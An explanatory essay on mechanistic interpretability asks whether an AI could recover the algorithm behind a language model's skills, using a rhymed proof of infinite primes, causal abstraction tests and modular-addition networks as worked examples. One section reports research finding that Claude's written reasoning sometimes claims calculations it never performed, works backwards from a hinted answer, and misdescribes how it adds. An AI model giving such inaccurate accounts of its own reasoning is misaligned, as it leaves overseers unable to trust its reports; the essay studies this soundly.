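# Could an AI Recover the Algorithm Behind a Language Model's Skills?

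## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These programs sometimes combine skills in ways that no programmer spelled out. A well-known early example involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. When Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft began experimenting with an early version, they asked it for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it wrote one. Bubeck was so impressed by both the mathematics and the verse that he struggled to understand what he was dealing with, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times.

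The Microsoft group later argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 was a step towards a machine with the full range of human abilities. Critics thought this was closer to publicity than to science, and outsiders could not check the claims because the public never had the version Microsoft tested. The poem now looks like a modest feat. It restated a proof more than two thousand years old, whereas an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude has since produced a new result on how the primes are distributed, which mathematicians quoted in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* take seriously.

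Some computation turned a request into a rhymed proof, whatever one thinks the poem proved about intelligence. Could a sufficiently capable AI examine the network and write out that computation as an explicit algorithm, meaning a procedure in named steps that runs without the original network? Mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this kind of work, explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Chris Olah coined the name while he was at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes an early definition that compares the work to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program, which is hard for people to read, back into readable source code.

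### A proof in two lines

A couplet is enough to hold the proof:

> Suppose you list the primes from first to last;
> Their product, plus one, shows a prime you passed.

Euclid showed that no finite list can contain all the primes. If you multiply the primes on any finite list together and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the result must have one that is not on the list.

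The couplet must make a correct argument, rhyme, be grammatical and keep its metre (ten syllables per line, with the stress on every second one). Replacing "passed" with "missed" keeps the argument correct but breaks the rhyme. Replacing "shows" with "uncovers" makes the second line two syllables too long. The subtlest error comes from substituting "is a prime you passed", which fits the metre, rhyme and grammar but makes the argument wrong. The product of the listed primes plus one must have a prime factor that isn't on the list, but it need not be prime itself. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

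So a procedure that reliably writes such couplets must let arithmetic, sound and grammar all bear on the choice of a single word. (A model could also get one right by luck, or because it met something very similar in training. One good couplet cannot settle which.)

### One run of the network

Nearly all leading language models share a design called the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts in order. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's row of numbers in a table. Each row is a vector, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. The numbers in the table are weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. The numbers the network computes from a particular input are called activations,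 and they change with the input.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector at every position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $x^{l}$ is its state on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{FFN}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

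Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each block contributed to it. These contributions are not independent, since what later blocks add depends on what earlier ones added.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at every position so far, multiplies the query by each key to get a relevance score, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes transformed versions of those vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the current position. Separate sets of weights determine which positions the head draws on and what information it brings over. At the end of the couplet's second line, a head could in principle bring over information from "last" about how that word sounds.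 Finding out whether any real model does this requires an experiment.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with two lists of weights. The first is a pattern, and the neuron's activation depends on how well the current vector matches it. The second is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activation. Researchers therefore often think of these blocks as a kind of memory that matches patterns and writes back the content stored with them.

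After the last layer, the program converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A sampling rule then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or, at the setting called temperature 0, by always taking the most probable one. The program appends the token to the text and begins again. The couplet has eighteen words, some punctuation and a line break, so generating it takes roughly two dozen forward passes. Only the text so far carries over from one pass to the next, along with stored intermediate results that the program could recompute from it.

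### Features, circuits and superposition

Heads and neurons are places where computation happens, but nothing marks what each one computes, so researchers need separate terms to describe that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the places components and treats features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something identifiable, such as "rhymes with last".

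The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) build on this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they concede that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Counting every function of the input as a feature is far too broad, while counting only properties that people understand leaves out anything a model has discovered and people have not. They tentatively define features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

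A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the search for circuits as a search for the smallest such set. The evidence for a circuit comes largely from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation or a weight and observes the effect on the output. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised the question and its answer, there would have been no intermediate "Texas" to replace. Such a result holds for the particular change the researchers made, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the choice of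 interventions as part of the definition.

All this would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Some do, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

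Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five features, of unequal importance, through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

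Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at about −0.81 on the other two. A threshold can filter that out. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, the absent feature between them registers at 0.62, while the two that are present register at only 0.19 each. Storing features this way is therefore useful only if they seldom occur together.

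In two dimensions the gain is small, but the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with dimension, and the vectors in a language model have many dimensions. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a model can be expected to have few features active at any moment, many more neurons than that, many more features than neurons, and many more possible combinations of features than individual features. Someone looking for the part of a model that handles rhyme may therefore find that a neuron active at the word "passed" is just as active in a tax form. It is uncertain how far the toy results carry over to real networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called this very unclear.

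### Why nobody wrote the procedure

People wrote only a short part of a language model's program. The code fills a few screens, according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since published a Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small GPT-type model without outside software. In a note at the top, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), he calls the file "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency". He is right in the sense that the file contains every rule for computing with the weights and adjusting them, but it has no rules about rhyme or primes.

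A language model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them by a method called gradient descent. The training program takes a stretch of text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token at each position, and compares them with the token that actually follows. For every weight, it works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the right token more probable. It then shifts each weight a little in that direction and moves on to more text.

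If the training text includes a lot of rhymed verse, weights that happen to carry the sound of one line's ending to the end of the next will improve the predictions, and the updates will strengthen them. The same goes for whatever helps to predict the next step of a proof. After enough updates, the network can contain working procedures for both, although nobody chose their steps and the training program doesn't record them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a similar description, in which developers design the rules of training and the behaviour emerges from billions of adjusted connections.

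There is also little reason to assume that the procedure resembles a poet's or a mathematician's. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, already beats people at predicting the next token. A model trained to be that good at a task people do badly may well use methods that people lack.

### Four claims

Whether an AI could recover the procedure depends on four claims, and people who disagree about the answer are often disagreeing about different ones.

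1. The weights and the sampling rule determine the model's behaviour, so some mechanical description of it exists.
2. A much shorter or better organised description exists.
3. A reader, human or AI, could find that description at feasible cost.
4. Someone could check that it is the model's own procedure.

Claim 1 is nearly trivial, because the weights and a program that runs them are already a mechanical description. A language model can give different answers to the same question, mostly because the sampling rule draws at random, but the random numbers can be recorded as part of the description. A subtler objection is that answers still vary at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman.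 It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The texts had differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and the software changed that order according to how many requests it was processing together. When the researchers rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The number of requests was an input that nobody had listed, and it caused variation that had looked random.

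However, a reader learns almost nothing from a description of this kind. For the couplet, it is an enormous list of correct multiplications and additions, none of which can be identified as the step that found a rhyme for "last". The dispute is about the other three claims.

The case for claim 2 starts with models' ability to write acceptable verse on subjects they have never met in verse. They cannot have stored each poem, so they must use some of the same machinery for many poems, and a compact description could capture that shared machinery. The case against, familiar from the debate over whether trained networks are inherently inscrutable, is that such a skill may consist largely of a vast number of particular facts that cannot be summarised. Superposition, in which features share neurons, complicates the question. Elhage and colleagues suspect that a trained network in effect noisily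 simulates a much larger network whose features do not share neurons. If so, a clean description could have more parts than the network and help the reader more by being organised than by being short. Claim 2 is worded "shorter or better organised" to allow for this possibility.

Claim 3 concerns effort, because a description could exist but take too much work to find. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, roughly the length of the couplet, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation. An AI reader could put in far more hours than any team of people, but more hours may not be what the problem needs. Access is also a constraint. OpenAI never published the details of how it built GPT-4, so outsiders who want to study how a model produces a rhymed proof internally have to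 use another model.

Claim 4 is easy to overlook because a good explanation can feel correct before anyone has tested it. Two programs could print the same couplet by different methods. The first chooses "passed" before it writes the second line and fits the other words to it. The second writes one word after another and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. A reader can't tell from the couplet which program produced it. (Researchers at Anthropic expected Claude to work like the second program but found evidence that it plans its rhymes.) Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat validation as a separate step, after breaking the network into parts and describing what the parts do. A more capable AI reader would still need that step, and may need it more, because it could write a convincing account of either program.

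## What counts as extracting a learned algorithm

Two programs can print the same couplet by different methods, so nobody can check a recovered procedure without first deciding what the extraction should produce. People use "extracting the algorithm" to mean at least four different things, some much harder than others.

### Four possible deliverables

The network itself, rewritten as code, meets the least demanding standard. Karpathy's 200-line file with trained weights pasted in would qualify. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) offers a more structured version for GPT-2-type transformers. It translates the network into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and gives a named variable to every path that information can take through the layers. If the network's rescaling steps behave linearly,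 the resulting program provably has the same outputs as the network. However, the program's size grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it needs simplifying before anyone can use it. Rewriting the weights as code confirms only claim 1, that a mechanical description exists. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

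A reader could also deliver a new program that has the same outputs. Suppose you ask a capable AI for a script that writes rhymed proofs. The script might contain a pronouncing dictionary, a syllable counter and a template for Euclid's argument, and it might print the couplet about primes word for word. The AI could write all this without ever opening the network. You would then know that a short program can write such couplets, but you would have learned nothing about how Claude or GPT-4 does it. You couldn't use the script to predict whether the choice of "passed" comes before the rest of the second line, or what the network will write if someone suppresses its representation of "last". Comparing the two on more poems would not fix this, because procedures with different steps can agree on every input. (Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, have learned at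 least two different algorithms for it.)

A program counts as the network's learned algorithm only if its steps match the network's. Researchers call such a program faithful. For example, if the network finds the rhyme first and then builds the line towards it, the program must do the same. If the network represents the sound of "last" separately from its meaning, the program needs a variable for each.

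A program can be faithful to a model without being readable. A faithful program for rhymed proofs might have millions of variables, most of them with no name in any human language, while "it thinks of a rhyme and works backwards" is easy to follow but could be false. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls for both qualities, describing the field's aim as "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. An AI reader might not need the algorithm to be intelligible, but the people who have to decide whether to believe that AI probably would.

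### Swapping states between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory that gives "the steps match" a precise meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the algorithm and the network alike as sets of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The algorithm $H$ is an abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the comparison covers,

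$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. You can change the network, run it and translate the result, or you can translate the change and run the changed algorithm. The two results must match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the definition therefore assigns every variable its own block of the network.

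The intervention is usually a swap. Researchers run the network on one input and save the part of its internal state that supposedly holds a certain variable. They then run it on another input, paste in the saved part and let the network finish. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand, based on a task that psychologists have set for children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, works out whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results. The network receives the objects as numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$, and its first layer has four neurons:

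$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

Write $a$ for $h_1+h_2$ and $b$ for $h_3+h_4$. A second layer and an output neuron then compute

$$y=\max\big(0,\;|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\big)$$

and the answer is "yes" when $y$ is 0. The proposed mapping is that the first pair matches when $h_1=h_2$, and the second pair matches when $h_3=h_4$. To test the variable for the first pair, save $h_1$ and $h_2$ from input B and paste them into a run on input A:

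| Run | $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $y$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Input B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| A with $h_1,h_2$ from B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

Both inputs give "no" without the swap, so the swap cannot have copied the "yes" from input B. The "yes" comes from combining a mismatch in B's first pair with a mismatch in A's second pair, as the algorithm predicts.

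A rival algorithm compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares those two results. When every object is 0 or 1, it gives the right answer on all sixteen possible inputs, because both algorithms amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both leave every neuron inside the network at 0, even though the first and third objects match only in the first input. These neurons therefore can't represent whether the first and third objects match, so the rival is not the network's algorithm.

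Trained networks seldom match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, no sets of neurons lined up with the algorithm's variables. Researchers found the variables only after rotating the space of activations, because the variables lay along directions that involved many neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find such a rotation.

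The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps whose result the algorithm predicts correctly. Because this score is an average, it doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fails on. An algorithm for rhyming might hold for full rhymes like "last" and "passed" but fail for half-rhymes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by which of them can exchange states successfully, to find where a proposed algorithm holds.

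### Putting the code back

A more direct check is the replacement test, which removes part of the network, puts the extracted code in its place and checks whether the whole still works. In the pair-matching network, one could replace the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ with a line of code that sends on 1 and 0 if the first two objects differ, and 0 and 0 if they match. For the objects 0 and 1, the original neurons would have sent on 0 and 1, but the next layer uses only their sum, so all sixteen answers stay the same. The code has to reproduce what the rest of the network uses, which may be less than the exact activations.

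The test ignores how each replaced part works inside. If someone replaced a whole language model at once, the test would only compare outputs, and the freshly written verse script could pass. The test becomes more informative as the replaced parts get smaller, because more of the network's own sequence of steps has to stay intact around them.

A replacement test also needs a comparison with deleting the part, since a useless part is easy to replace. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which replaces attention heads with short programs, makes this comparison and concludes that deleting the heads it replaced first also does little harm.

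### When several algorithms pass

More than one algorithm can earn a perfect score on swaps, so a perfect score doesn't settle which one a network learned. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. The neurons in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map each onto the network that would hold up under swaps. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, with a total of 159 mappings across the two.

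As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping. Preferring simpler explanations did not single one out either. These explanations are therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense, which requires that the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for a quantity.

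The totals overstate the problem in one respect, because they count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two conflicting explanations. Someone who wants to know how a model rhymes may not care which neurons are involved. XOR is also a very small task, so many different explanations can fit it. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its parts, so fewer explanations may fit it. But nobody has shown this, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models to demonstrate it. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

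Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something more sweeping. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task. Their proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs never lead to the same internal state at any layer;
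- every layer has states that lead to each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that different inputs leave the network in different states. Each state then identifies its input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore implement the algorithm itself by, in effect, looking up the input, working out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and, after a swap, selecting a state that leads to the predicted answer. The theorem does not cover the pair-matching network, because that network gives inputs such as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 the same state. Transformers are not exempt in this way, because Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

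Their experiments show that the danger arises in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names occur. With a flexible non-linear mapping, it scored 100 per cent on swaps in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, because the mapping itself had learned the task.

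One reply is to allow only simple mappings. The same experiments offer some support for this. The scores of linear mappings roughly followed the model's skill as it grew during training, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this reply intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally.

Simple mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 requires carrying a one, while adding 18 + 11 does not. If the model stores the carry in a variable, copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using only rotations found no such variable, but one using a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a variable that did well on this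 swap test.

The mapping had combined two directions that appear unrelated. Activations for sums with a carry differ from those for sums without one along the first direction, and moving activations along the second raises or lowers the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly seems to need them. However, models can compensate for missing parts, and a carry variable might still exist in some non-linear form. With the same method, they also found apparent evidence that another model follows an absurd grammar rule, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

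Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is strange, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the pair-matching example, the original algorithm and its rival give the same outputs on the first sixteen inputs, but they disagree on the input 0, 1, 0, 2, which includes a new object, numbered 2. The original algorithm predicts "yes" because neither pair matches. The rival predicts "no" because the first and third objects match while the second and fourth differ. The network's $y$ is 0, which means "yes", as the original algorithm predicts.

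Sutter and colleagues also have evidence for this reply. When they tested a non-linear mapping on names absent from its training data, its score on the mango sentences collapsed. I don't think testing on new inputs fully solves the problem, though, because two different algorithms can both generalize correctly to every new case that anyone thinks of trying.

Whether it matters that more than one explanation passes the tests depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to control a model may be happy with either of two successful explanations. Someone who wants to know whether the model plans its rhymes needs more, but not necessarily a unique program. If every program that passes the tests chooses the rhyme before writing the line, that person has recovered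 that much of the procedure, even if the programs differ in other ways.

### One forward pass or the whole poem

All these tests examine steps inside a network, but the couplet takes about two dozen forward passes, so the algorithm for writing it also includes the sampling loop that connects them. The loop is only a few lines of code, and most of the difficulty lies in the forward pass, which it calls as a subroutine. But some steps can be understood only across several passes. If the network selects "passed" at the line break, that choice has to influence every word up to the end of the line. A swap at the line break can test this if the researcher lets the model finish the line before judging the result.

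Many models now also write out reasoning before they answer. Before writing the poem, such a model might list words that rhyme with "last" and reject a draft that breaks the metre. This text is part of the algorithm because later passes take it as input. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, and the text lets the model spread a longer calculation over many passes. Someone who studied only the final two dozen passes would miss the rejected draft and the reason for rejecting it.

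Written reasoning is also much easier to test than activations. A researcher could replace "passed" with "cast" in the list of rhymes and let the model continue. If the couplet still ends in "passed", the choice probably came from somewhere else. If it ends in "cast", the list served as working memory, but it still shows only part of the procedure. The model found that "passed" rhymes with "last" inside the forward passes that wrote the list, and the list does not show how.

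A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe its computation. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal features. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

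Explanations that a model gives afterwards have the same weakness. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but researchers found that it used a different method internally. They suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations but learn to do it in whatever way training favours. The 2026 results on Llama make such explanations harder to trust, because a swap test appeared to confirm that Llama carries the one, as most people would expect, yet removing the supposed carry variable made almost no difference to its sums. Written reasoning therefore belongs in the recovered algorithm as text the model uses in later passes, but its claims about the model's inner workings are hypotheses to test.

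## Small networks whose algorithms have been recovered

Claude's account of how it adds was wrong, and finding the actual method in a model that size is hard. In some much smaller networks, researchers have worked out the whole procedure and tested it against the weights. The best-known case is modular addition, in which you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $P$. On a clock face, $P$ is 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

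Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo $P = 113$. The input is three tokens: a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its output. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and roughly 227,000 weights in total.

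There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It had memorised those after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other questions climbed to nearly 100 per cent only around the 10,000th pass, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Because the network could now answer thousands of questions it wasn't trained on, it must have been doing more than looking up stored answers.

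### Addition by rotation

The network arranges the numbers from 0 to 112 around circles. The vector for $a$ contains the coordinates of a point on each circle,

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, differs from circle to circle. Raising $a$ by one turns the point through the angle $w$. Adding $b$ therefore means turning the point for $a$ through a further angle $wb$, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the place where it lands:

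$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

A weighted sum can't multiply one activation by another, so the network uses attention for the multiplications. In two of the heads, the share of attention that goes to $a$ is close to one half plus a multiple of $\cos wa-\cos wb$, with a similar term for the sines. Each of these heads multiplies this share by the vector it brings over from $a$, which also contains cosines and sines, so its output includes products such as $\cos wa\cos wb$. The other two heads mostly amplify the original cosines and sines. The neurons assemble the two sums above from the heads' outputs.

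The output weights then compute a score for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

For any given $c$, $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants, so a weighted sum is enough to compute the score. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when $c$ is the correct remainder.

The case $P=7$ is small enough to do by hand. Take 5 + 4, which should give 2, and let $k=1$, so that each step is a seventh of a turn. The point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975) and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

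$$\cos w(5+4)=0.200-0.423=-0.223,\qquad \sin w(5+4)=0.878+0.097=0.975$$

and (−0.223, 0.975) is the point for 2. Nothing had to divide by 7, because nine steps around the circle end in the same place as two. The scores come out as follows:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
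| Sum of both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one circle, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Adding a second circle increases that lead to 1.60, because answers that score high on one circle tend to score low on the other. Using more than one circle matters much more when $P$ is 113. On the circle with $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but on the circle with $k=35$ it scores −0.990. The trained network relied on five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

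This algorithm takes only a few lines of code. For each $c$ from 0 to 112, the code multiplies each of the five cosines by a constant and adds up the results, then returns the $c$ with the largest total. Someone who had seen only the network's answers would have written an even shorter program, which adds $a$ and $b$ and takes the remainder. That program would give the same answers, but none of its steps would match the network's.

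### Testing the account against the weights

If the account is right, waves of these five frequencies should appear throughout the network, and they do. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55 per cent. The formula with five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores (113 for each of 12,769 questions). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency.

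Such matches could still be a by-product of some other computation, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured the effect by the network's loss, a penalty that is near zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer and about 4.7 when it spreads probability evenly over the 113 answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024.

- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.
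- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70 per cent.
- Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

The third result is the most striking because deleting what the explanation leaves out improved the network. The missing 5 per cent therefore does not seem to be an unnoticed part of the method. The improvement was tiny in absolute terms, though, because the loss was already close to zero.

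Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies. Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers trace how it developed during training. When they removed the five frequencies from partly trained versions of the original network, the damage to its performance increased from about the 1,400th pass onwards. The algorithm was therefore developing for thousands of passes before it affected the network's accuracy on unseen questions.

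This is about as good as the evidence for a recovered algorithm gets, and it supports all four claims for this network. It also took a great deal of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, for one circuit in one layer. (In 2026, researchers began testing whether AI systems can simulate small transformers from their weights.)

### One task, several algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. One method, which they call the Clock, rotates points around a circle. When they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, which prevents it from multiplying, the network still learned to add perfectly, by a different method they call the Pizza.

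The Pizza method starts with the same circles but then takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which is a plain average. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. With $P=7$, for example, the midpoint for 4 and 5 lies on the same line as the midpoint for 1 and 1, on the opposite side of the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on while ignoring the side, and for this it needs absolute values, which neurons can easily compute. The resulting score is

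$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor leaves a fingerprint. In the Clock method, the right answer's score on a given circle is the same for every question. In the Pizza method, it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With $P=7$ and $k=1$, four pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | 1, 1 | 4, 5 | 0, 2 | 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score for the answer 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
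| Pizza score for the answer 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The method works poorly when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a twelve-hour clock it would fail completely for 1 and 7, because the midpoint is exactly at the centre, just as it is for 2 and 8. Using several circles makes up for this, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

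Zhong and colleagues tested for the fingerprint by isolating one circle at a time in their fixed-attention network, which added modulo 59. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They also trained many networks with attention between fixed and normal, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock, while those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza. Some networks ran imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side.

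Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out questions met the researchers' strict test for circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. So even for a task this simple, researchers who can explain one network that performs it perfectly may not be able to explain another.

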